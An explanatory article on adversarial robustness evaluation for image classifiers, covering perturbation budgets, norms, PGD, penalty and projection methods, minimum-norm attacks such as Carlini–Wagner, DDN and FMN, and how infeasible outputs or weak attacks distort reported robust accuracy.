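# Can a reported attack success rate be trusted? Perturbation limits and attack settings in adversarial robustness evaluation

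## What a robustness evaluation measures, and the two ways it goes wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that sorts photographs into classes, and a person looking at the altered photograph notices nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, formulated the search for such inputs as an optimisation problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

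Their explanation is that many small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, so testing a model on noisy pictures gives little information about its worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) quantify the weakness of random testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

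So evaluators attack the model instead. For each test image, an optimiser searches for a small, permitted change that makes the model err, and the evaluator counts how many images the model still classifies correctly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. A standard network classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0% under attack. They add that even the better-defended networks are far less robust than human vision.

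A figure like that 0% is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, and an attack can mislead in two ways. It may return changes larger than the rules permit, and counting those as successes makes the model look weaker than the evidence warrants. It may also search badly and miss successes that exist, which makes the model look stronger than it is. A single evaluation can contain both errors.

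### What the attacker may do

The threat model sets the rules for the attack. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). They advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the model and its defence work. To limit the attacker's capabilities, the threat model specifies how to measure the distance between the original image and the changed one, and sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest distance allowed.

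Without such a statement, nobody can show a robustness claim to be false. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 distance. Someone who fools it with a change that exceeds the ℓ2 limit but is small by another distance measure has learned something useful about the model, but has not disproved the claim.

Four distances cover most of the literature. Treat an image as a list of n numbers, each between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes. For p of 1 or more, the ℓp distance is

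$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The ℓ∞ distance is the limit of this as p grows, while ℓ0 is written in the same notation but simply counts the changed pixels. The table gives all four distances for two changes to a 28-by-28 grey-scale image, which has 784 pixels.

| Distance | What it measures | Ten black pixels turned white | Every pixel shifted by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
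| ℓ0 | How many pixels changed | 10 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 10 | 7.84 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 3.16 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 1 | 0.01 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows the faint overall shift but not the ten white dots, while an ℓ0 budget of 20 allows the dots but not the shift. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without its distance measure and ε. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

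Evaluations that use the same named distance can still calculate it differently. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once under ℓ0 if any of its three colour values changes. An earlier attack they compare against counts each colour value separately, so changing all three values of one pixel scores 1 by the first method and 3 by the second. They also say that none of the distances they discuss perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

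The changed image must also be a valid image, so every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1, whatever ε is. This limit is called the box constraint. A pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, even if ε is 8/255 (about 0.031). A changed input that meets every limit of the threat model, including the box constraint, is called a feasible example.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct class, $x'$ for the changed image and $d$ for the distance. The classifier computes a score $z_i(x')$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two standard forms of the attack side by side. One fixes the budget and looks for the most damage:

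$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

A fixed-budget attack searches the valid images within ε of the original for the one with the highest loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The other form fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') \ge z_y(x'), \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

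A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. The size of the smallest such change is the image's robustness radius. This is the older form of attack. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version using the ℓ2 distance. They could not solve it exactly, so they replaced the hard requirement with a weighted penalty, which is the idea behind penalty methods.

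The two forms are closely related. No fixed-budget attack at ε can succeed on an image whose robustness radius is larger than ε, while a perfect attack always succeeds if the radius is smaller. A fixed-budget attack therefore tests whether an image is robust at one ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance, and the distances for all test images give the share that survive at any ε.

### The loss, and the basic attack

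Most fixed-budget attacks use one of two losses, or a close relative. Cross-entropy is the loss with which people ordinarily train classifiers. It first turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The margin loss skips the probabilities and compares scores directly. It is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class:

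$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for frog. The probability of cat is 0.60, the cross-entropy is 0.50 and the margin loss is −0.5. An attack then shifts the scores to 1.6, 1.9 and −1.0. The cross-entropy rises to 0.89 and the margin loss to +0.3, and the model now classifies the picture as a dog.

The sign of the margin loss shows whether the attack worked, because the loss is positive when the model errs. Cross-entropy with k classes guarantees an error only when it exceeds ln k, because the right class then has a probability below 1/k and some other class must have a higher one. This threshold is about 2.3 for ten classes and about 1.1 for the three classes here, so the model already misclassifies the cat picture at a cross-entropy too low to guarantee an error.

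Neither problem has a formula for its solution when the model is a neural network, so attacks proceed by small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update for the ℓ∞ distance:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

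The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every pixel then moves by the step size α. The projection Π moves any point that has left the permitted set back into it. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps being pushed upwards goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there. A pixel that starts at 0.99 stops at 1.00, because it reaches the box constraint before the ε limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of the full size ε. The choice of step count, step size and number of starting points can determine the result.

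### Why the result is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. An image consists of thousands of numbers, so nobody can check every permitted change. An attack checks a few that are likely to fool the model. If one does, the altered image proves that the model is not robust on that image. If none does, either no such change exists or the attack missed it. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore at least as large as the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Similarly, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is at least the true minimum.

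The history of defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, shows how loose the bound can be. Against the attacks of its day, the defence cut the success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks. The earlier evaluations had overestimated the defence's robustness because their attacks were too weak.

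PGD may be harder to improve on than this story suggests. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. That reading seems fair, but their evidence comes from particular networks, and a new defence may well make the loss harder to maximise.

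A high robust accuracy may thus reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the figure alone. Sometimes a comparison of results reveals a weak attack. Narrowing the set of permitted perturbations cannot make the true worst case worse, yet *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out that an attack with finite computing time may succeed more often after the narrowing, because the optimiser faces a different geometry. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds on robustness, but they are much harder to carry out, and for most networks attacks provide the only evidence available.

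### What an infeasible output does to the bound

Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every success the evaluator counts is a real counterexample inside the permitted set. An altered picture at distance 2ε proves that the model errs at that distance, but not that it errs within ε. If the evaluator counts it anyway, the reported accuracy can fall below the true one, and it is no longer an upper or a lower bound. It may be too low because of successes outside the permitted set or too high because the attack missed counterexamples inside it, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

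For attacks that have no built-in limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend setting a threshold, stating it, and counting anything beyond it as a failure. This calls for two success rates. The raw success rate is the share of inputs for which the attack's output fools the model, whether or not that output is feasible. The valid success rate is the share for which the output both fools the model and is feasible. There is precedent for separating them. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which attacks models that use tabular data, reports a "feasible success rate" that counts only misclassified examples that also satisfy the constraints on the data. For images, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines success as misclassification at a distance of at most ε. Its formula does not test the box constraint, which the paper lists among the conditions of the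 attack, so anyone who codes only the formula needs to add that check separately.

### A share of what?

Papers also divide by different totals. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks, divide by all test inputs. An image that the model already gets wrong needs no change at all, so it counts as a success at distance zero, and robust accuracy is simply 1 minus the success rate. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide only by the inputs that the model first classified correctly, in order to separate the attack's work from the model's ordinary mistakes. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) follows the same convention. Under it the conversion is

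$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

where clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right.

The two conventions can give very different success rates. Suppose a poor model classifies 50 of 100 images correctly, and an attack fools it on 10 of those 50. The success rate is 20% if only the images the model first classified correctly are counted, and 60% if all 100 are. Robust accuracy is 40% either way, so it is safer to compare across papers, provided the distance, the ε and the test images match.

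### One hundred images

Now suppose a better model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack on those 90 produces altered versions of 80 that the model misclassifies, but 30 of the 80 altered images are farther than ε from their originals. A stronger attack on those 30 originals then finds misclassified versions within ε for 15 of them. Success rates are shares of the 90 images the model originally classified correctly.

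| What the evaluator counts | Images fooled | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output of the first attack (raw) | 80 | 80/90 = 89% | 10% |
| Only its feasible outputs (valid) | 50 | 50/90 = 56% | 40% |
| Feasible outputs of both attacks (valid) | 65 | 65/90 = 72% | 25% |

The 10% figure is not evidence of robust accuracy at ε, because 30 of the successes behind it used changes that were not permitted. The 40% figure is a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because each of the 50 remaining successes is a real counterexample. But it is 15 points higher than the figure from the stronger attack. For those 15 images, a permitted change could fool the model, but the first attack returned one that was not permitted.

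An attack that exceeds its perturbation limit spends part of its search outside the permitted set, and discarding its illegal outputs afterwards does not replace the missed search inside that set. An evaluator who stops at 40% has removed the illegal outputs but not corrected for the incomplete search, so the figure overstates the model's robustness. Even 25% is only an upper bound. Both attacks failed to find a permitted change on 15 of the 25 surviving images, but the other 10 were tested only with the first, weaker attack, and a further search might lower the figure again.

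## How attacks keep within their limits: projection, penalties and adjustable bounds

Whether an attack can return an infeasible output depends mostly on how it enforces the limits while it searches. PGD projects after every step, so its outputs are feasible by construction. Other attacks penalize changes that exceed the limit, or have no preset limit and look for the smallest change they can find. Each approach can fail in its own way, and checking distances will miss some of these faults because they leave every output feasible.

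### Projection

An exact projection picks the permitted point nearest in straight-line distance to $u$, the point that a gradient step has reached. Write $\delta = u - x$ for the total change so far. Under ℓ∞, both limits apply pixel by pixel, and so does the projection:

$$x'_i = \min\big(\max(u_i,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; 0),\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; 1\big)$$

Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the ε limit and to the valid pixel range, in either order, gives exactly this point.

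Under ℓ2, the points within ε of the original form a ball. Projection onto the ball shortens the change without altering its direction:

$$\delta' = \delta \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big)$$

The box constraint also requires every pixel to stay within its valid range. Rescaling the perturbation and clipping the pixels gives a feasible image in either order, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values, and rescaling shrinks every change and keeps its sign. Neither order generally finds the nearest feasible point, but Liang and colleagues observed that clipping first comes much closer to it. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, clips first for ℓ2 in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks.

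Projection onto an ℓ1 ball subtracts the same amount $s$ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than $s$ to zero, with $s$ chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. Projection onto an ℓ0 ball keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the others.

A two-pixel example shows how much the order can matter. The pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, ε is 0.3, and a gradient step has pushed them up by 0.8 and 0.3. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1. The table gives the two changes that remain after projection.

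| Distance | Ball first, then box | Box first, then ball | Nearest feasible point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | 0.100 and 0.105 | 0.095 and 0.285 | 0.100 and 0.283 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

Every entry is feasible. But when the ball projection comes first, the ℓ2 change has a length of only 0.145 out of a permitted 0.3, and the ℓ1 change adds up to only 0.1. In the ℓ1 case, the projection gave the whole budget to the first pixel. Clipping then removed two thirds of it, and none of that freed budget went to the second pixel.

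### The ℓ1 ball inside the box

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found this fault in two published ℓ1 versions of PGD. Both projected onto the ball and then clipped. The exact projection onto the part of the ball that lies inside the box needs only one addition to the subtraction rule. Let $\gamma_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has left in the direction of its change. Then

$$|\delta'_i| = \max\big(0,\; \min(|\delta_i| - s,\; \gamma_i)\big)$$

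where $s$ is zero if the clipped changes already fit the budget, and otherwise the amount that makes them add up to exactly ε. In the two-pixel case $s$ is 0.1. For an image of $d$ values, an algorithm can find $s$ by sorting, in a time proportional to $d \log d$, which is essentially what the ball alone costs. So there is no saving to set against the weaker attack.

The box matters most under ℓ1 because the budgets are so large. Croce and Hein use ε = 12 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Without the box, the steepest ℓ1 step would put the entire budget into the most sensitive pixel value, but the box prevents any value from changing by more than 1. Croce and Hein calculate that, for random images, the steepest step that stays within the box changes about 25 values on average.

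They also proved that the two-stage projection never lands farther from the original than the exact one, and that under fairly weak conditions it lands strictly nearer. In a simulation with random images, the gap was large whenever a step changed fewer than about 50 of the roughly 3,000 values. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the two-stage one ended deep inside it. SLIDE, one of the two older attacks, changes 31 values per step, so it has trouble reaching large parts of the permitted set, including regions near the surface where it can use its full budget.

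When Croce and Hein put the exact projection into the older attacks and their own, it raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every run, though only slightly for the older attacks. Their full attack, ℓ1-APGD, gained much more. With 100 iterations each, it brought robust accuracy below SLIDE's figure on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models, by between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points. On the twelfth, it did 8.1 points worse than SLIDE. That model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are useless to an attack even though the model is not robust. The exact projection explains only part of ℓ1-APGD's gains, because the attack also adapts the number of values it changes per step and begins its search outside the budget.

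Earlier papers had reported robust accuracies of 53.0% and 59.63% for two of the models. An ensemble built around ℓ1-APGD cut these to 46.5% and 7.6%. A poor projection cannot be the only cause of the 52-point drop, but an evaluator could easily mistake the 6.5-point drop for a real difference between defences.

### What a penalty guarantees

Projection needs a formula or a fast algorithm for finding the nearest permitted point. Liang and colleagues point out that no formula is known for most distances other than the common ones, including those that perceptual attacks measure with a neural network. A penalty method instead drops the hard limit and subtracts a penalty for exceeding it, multiplied by a weight λ, from the attack's objective. The attack can then follow gradients as usual, but its result is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

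One dimension is enough to see why. Let δ be the distance the attack has moved, let the loss rise by 4 for every unit of distance, and set ε = 0.5. With a linear penalty the attack maximises

$$4\delta - \lambda \max(0,\; \delta - 0.5)$$

Beyond 0.5 the slope of this expression is 4 − λ. With λ = 1 the slope is +3, so moving outwards always increases the expression, and the point keeps moving until something else stops it. With λ = 10 the slope is −6 and the best point is exactly 0.5. A linear penalty keeps the point within the limit when λ is larger than the slope of the loss, but not when it is smaller.

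A quadratic penalty is smoother, which makes it easier to optimise, but it always gives some ground. The attack now maximises

$$4\delta - \lambda \max(0,\; \delta - 0.5)^2$$

Beyond the limit the slope is 4 − 2λ(δ − 0.5), which reaches zero at

$$\delta = 0.5 + \frac{4}{2\lambda}$$

With λ = 10 the point settles at 0.7, 40% over the limit, and with λ = 100 it settles at 0.52. No finite λ brings it back to 0.5, because the penalty has zero slope at the limit and a small excess is barely penalized.

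These calculations assume that the loss has the same slope everywhere. Suppose instead that the loss is 4δ², whose slope is 8δ. The slope at the limit is still 4, so a linear penalty with λ = 10 pulls the attack back if it is just outside the limit. But past δ = 1.25 the loss rises faster than the penalty, and the attack keeps moving outwards. A larger λ only moves this threshold further out, to λ/8. One long early step, or a random start too far out, can put the attack past it.

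Losses on real networks can steepen far more than this. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a loss based on cross-entropy averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold increase. A λ chosen from the gradient at the original image would be much too low.

Liang and colleagues had the same problem with PWCF, their general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which made slow progress towards feasibility because the loss outweighed the constraint. They solved it by capping the margin loss at 0.01 and cross-entropy at ln k for k classes, since the model is certain to misclassify the input above those values. Past the cap, the loss has zero gradient, so only the constraint affects how the solver moves the point. The attack no longer looks for the most damaging change, but this matters little for evaluation because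 a success rate counts errors regardless of their severity.

Even a well-chosen λ can't guarantee that an attack ends within the limit. With the linear penalty and λ = 10 again, an attack that moves by 0.05 times the slope adds 0.2 at each step inside the limit and subtracts 0.3 at each step outside it. Starting from zero, the point goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and back to 0.4, then keeps repeating the last five positions. The attack returns an infeasible point if it stops after three or six steps, but a feasible one if it stops after four or five. Smaller steps reduce the excess. A larger λ can move the point too far back. At λ = 100, a point at 0.6 moves back by 4.8, and the attack wastes its steps recovering.

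If an attack's final point lies outside the limit, the obvious repair is to project it back, if a projection exists, and then test the model again. The second test is essential because if the model errs only when the perturbation is 0.6 or larger, a point at 0.7 causes an error but its projection onto a limit of 0.5 does not. The attack can also check at every step whether the current point is within the limit and keep the most damaging one that is. This works even for distances without a projection formula.

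### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner use a weighted sum too, but they relax the opposite requirement. Theirs is a minimum-norm attack, so its hard requirement is that the model must err. In its untargeted ℓ2 form the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

over valid images. The second term is the lead of the right class over its closest rival, and it disappears as soon as a wrong class draws level. The weight $c$ sets the price of leaving the model's answer correct.

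If $c$ is too small, keeping the change small outweighs causing an error, and the attack stops while the model is still right. If $c$ is too large, the first steps reduce the correct class's lead as fast as possible with little weight on distance, and the search tends to end at a larger change than necessary. The attack itself has no ε, but if an evaluator later applies one, an example that exceeds it counts as a failed attack even if a smaller change would have worked.

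On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner tried weights from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They recommend the smallest weight that works. In 70% of cases this gave a distance within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% of cases within 30%. They find this weight by binary search, which repeatedly narrows the range of candidates. When they compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, for up to 200,000 steps per attack.

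The search has to run separately for each image because the best weight varies widely. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best weights that the attack found on MNIST, which range from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32). Adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images, often needed higher weights than ordinary networks. A single weight tuned on an undefended network would therefore probably fail more often on a defended one, making the defence look more robust than it is.

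For the box constraint the attack needs neither a penalty nor a projection. It optimises a new variable $w$ and computes each pixel as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. Carlini and Wagner compared this with two alternatives. Clipping after each step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stranded far outside the range, where the gradient is zero and nothing draws it back. With their best loss and random target classes, the average ℓ2 distances were 3.47 for the change of variable, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The choice of loss mattered more, with about a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst.

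The ℓ∞ version needed a different distance term. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient pushes back on one pixel and ignores another that is almost as far out. Reducing the first lets the second take over as the largest, and the search swings between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(0,\; \delta_i - \tau)$$

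where $f$ is the misclassification term. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all changes fall below τ, the attack lowers it by a tenth and continues from where it was; otherwise it stops. If the search fails to produce an adversarial example, the attack doubles $c$ and tries again.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change was, and reported the average distance next to the success rate. Rony and colleagues ran this attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had defended with adversarial training. It succeeded on 100% of the images, but the network's accuracy was still 73.0% when the changes had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5.

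### Moving the bound during the search

Rony and colleagues wanted to avoid the search for a weight altogether. Their attack, called DDN for "decoupled direction and norm", has a bound like PGD's but changes it at every step according to a yes-or-no test. It starts at the original image with ε = 1 and then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to length 1, multiply it by the step size and add it to the current change.
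2. If the previous image fooled the model, reduce ε by 5%. If it did not, increase ε by 5%.
3. Rescale the change so that its ℓ2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1, and round to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

The attack returns the smallest change that fooled the model. Because it uses the gradient only to set the direction of the change and the test only to set its length, it doesn't matter that cross-entropy can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search. Near the boundary between two classes, ε alternates between growing and shrinking. One step up and one step down multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so ε slowly shrinks and the search becomes finer. The 5% was also chosen deliberately, since a hundred successive reductions take ε from 1 to about 0.006, close to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

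DDN needs far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack to find changes of similar length. On 1,000 MNIST images, DDN found changes with an average length of 1.456 using 100 gradient computations and 1.5 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nine rounds of search for the weight, averaged 1.396 but needed about 54,000 gradient computations and 857 seconds. When Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 steps at a single weight, its average rose to 1.592 and it failed on 0.6% of the images. On CIFAR-10, DDN's changes were slightly shorter than those from the full Carlini and Wagner search, averaging 0.150 against 0.154.

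DDN handles only the ℓ2 distance. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. Each iteration first updates the bound and then the image. The rule for the bound depends on what has happened so far:

- **No adversarial example yet.** FMN estimates how far away the class boundary is and sets ε to reach it: 

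$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{\|\nabla L_{\text{margin}}\|_q}$$

- **The current image fools the model.** FMN reduces ε by a fraction γ, and never lets it exceed the smallest successful change so far.
- **An earlier image fooled the model but the current one does not.** FMN increases ε by the fraction γ, since the bound is probably only a little too tight.

The first rule estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the correct class's lead by how fast that lead can shrink per unit of distance. If the correct class leads by 0.6 and the gradient has norm 3, the boundary should be about 0.2 away. The gradient is measured in the ℓ$q$ norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so an ℓ∞ attack uses the ℓ1 norm and an ℓ2 attack uses the ℓ2 norm.

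FMN then moves the image one gradient step on the margin loss, projects it onto the new ball and clips it to the valid range. It shortens a change longer than ε but, unlike DDN, doesn't stretch a shorter one. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching hinders the search under the sparse distances, ℓ0 and ℓ1. Both γ and the step size shrink along a cosine curve, so the swings around the boundary die down. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later study of how to tune the attack, starts the search with an infinite ε, so the first steps are unconstrained.

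With tuning done separately for each image, FMN's median change on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 0.61 under ℓ2, compared with 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The advantage was clearer under ℓ1, at 3.04 against 3.75 for the best competitor. On one heavily defended MNIST model, DDN did better, with 0.79 against FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hampered FMN's early steps. This is plausible because a small gradient inflates the formula's distance estimate. With a lead of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.003, the estimate is 200, which is too large for the bound to constrain anything.

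FMN also has a weakness under ℓ1 that the 2021 paper does not test. It projects onto the ball before clipping, and Croce and Hein showed that this order is inexact. FMN was still the strongest ℓ1 attack in most of Pintor and colleagues' comparisons, but an exact projection might improve it.

DDN and FMN have no preset ε to exceed. Each returns either an image that fools the model, along with its distance from the original, or nothing. The evaluator then checks that distance against ε. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD this way on two networks trained on ImageNet. At an ℓ1 budget of 1, FMN fooled one network on 38.4% of the images and PGD on 31.4%. Under ℓ∞, the two attacks tied at 49.0% on the other network.

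### Leaving the bound on purpose

Some attacks deliberately exceed ε while searching but still return only feasible results. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations inside a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, always within the box. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects the current image onto the smaller set and continues from there. Croce and Hein reason that the most damaging permitted points probably lie on the edges and corners of the ℓ1 ball. An attack confined to that ball may need many steps to reach these points, but they lie in the interior of a larger ball. On the two models where they compared the variants, this schedule gave a higher loss and lower robust accuracy than searching at ε throughout. They plotted its results only from iteration 60 of 100, because the earlier images were outside the permitted set and not comparable.

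Pan, Wu and colleagues based an ℓ∞ attack on this idea in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (AAAI 2025). In each interval of 30 steps, their search loosens the bound for the first third, tightens it for a single step after two thirds, and keeps it at ε for the rest. The amount of loosening, which is also the step size, halves from one interval to the next. With ε = 8/255, the bound changes as follows, in units of 1/255:

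| Steps in the interval | First interval | Second interval | Third interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 11 to 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 22 to 30 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After every step, the attack copies the current image, clips the copy to the true ε and tests the model on it. If the model misclassifies the copy, the attack returns it. Otherwise, the search continues from the unclipped image. Images may exceed ε during the search, but every image the attack returns is within ε and has fooled the model. The published pseudocode doesn't include clipping to the valid pixel range at this point, so anyone who reimplements the attack from it should also clip the copy to between 0 and 1 before testing.

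Pan and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack on 105 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. They put AutoAttack's running time on each of the two leading CIFAR-10 models at more than 100 hours on a single graphics processor.

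It is harder to tell how much of this comes from loosening the bound. The attack also differs from AutoAttack in its loss, its choice of target classes and its restarts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation. Pan and colleagues did test the method with parts removed, and they conclude that the relaxation is crucial. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They note that widening the bound from ε to ε + α multiplies the volume of the search space by ((ε + α)/ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image in the first interval, that is 1.5 to the power 3,072, or about $10^{541}$. But a larger space is not in itself easier to search, and nearly all of this one lies outside the permitted set. Croce and Hein's point about edges and corners better explains why going outside the bound temporarily might help, although they made it for ℓ1 and Pan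 and colleagues' experiments use ℓ∞.

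## A measured case: perceptual attacks that leave their bound

Pan and colleagues' attack can search outside its limit because one line of code can clip an image back to an ℓ∞ budget. Perceptual attacks limit how different two images look, as estimated by a neural network, and no single line of code can bring an image back within that limit. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) built three such attacks in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Liang and colleagues later measured how often each one ended outside its bound, and one did so up to 73.8% of the time.

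### A distance measured by a neural network

The distance is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced. It compares what two images do inside an image classifier. Each layer of the network turns an image into a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (the activations) at every position. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the distance in four steps:

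1. Scale the list at every position to length 1.
2. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't outweigh small ones.
3. Join the results from all layers into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists for the two images.

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose the list at one position is (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the changed one. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of 0. In their evaluations, Laidlaw and colleagues measure distances with five layers of AlexNet, an older classifier. A distance of 0.5 then corresponds to turning every list of activations by about 13 degrees.

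The same LPIPS budget may mean different things in different papers. The standard formula, which *GreedyPixel* (2025) writes out in full, multiplies the differences by weights fitted to human judgements and adds up their squares without taking a root. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) also uses the squared scale. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the weights and take the root, so their budget of 0.5 would be 0.25 on an unweighted squared scale and a different number with the weights applied.

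They also compared the distance with human judgments. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and said whether the images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different.

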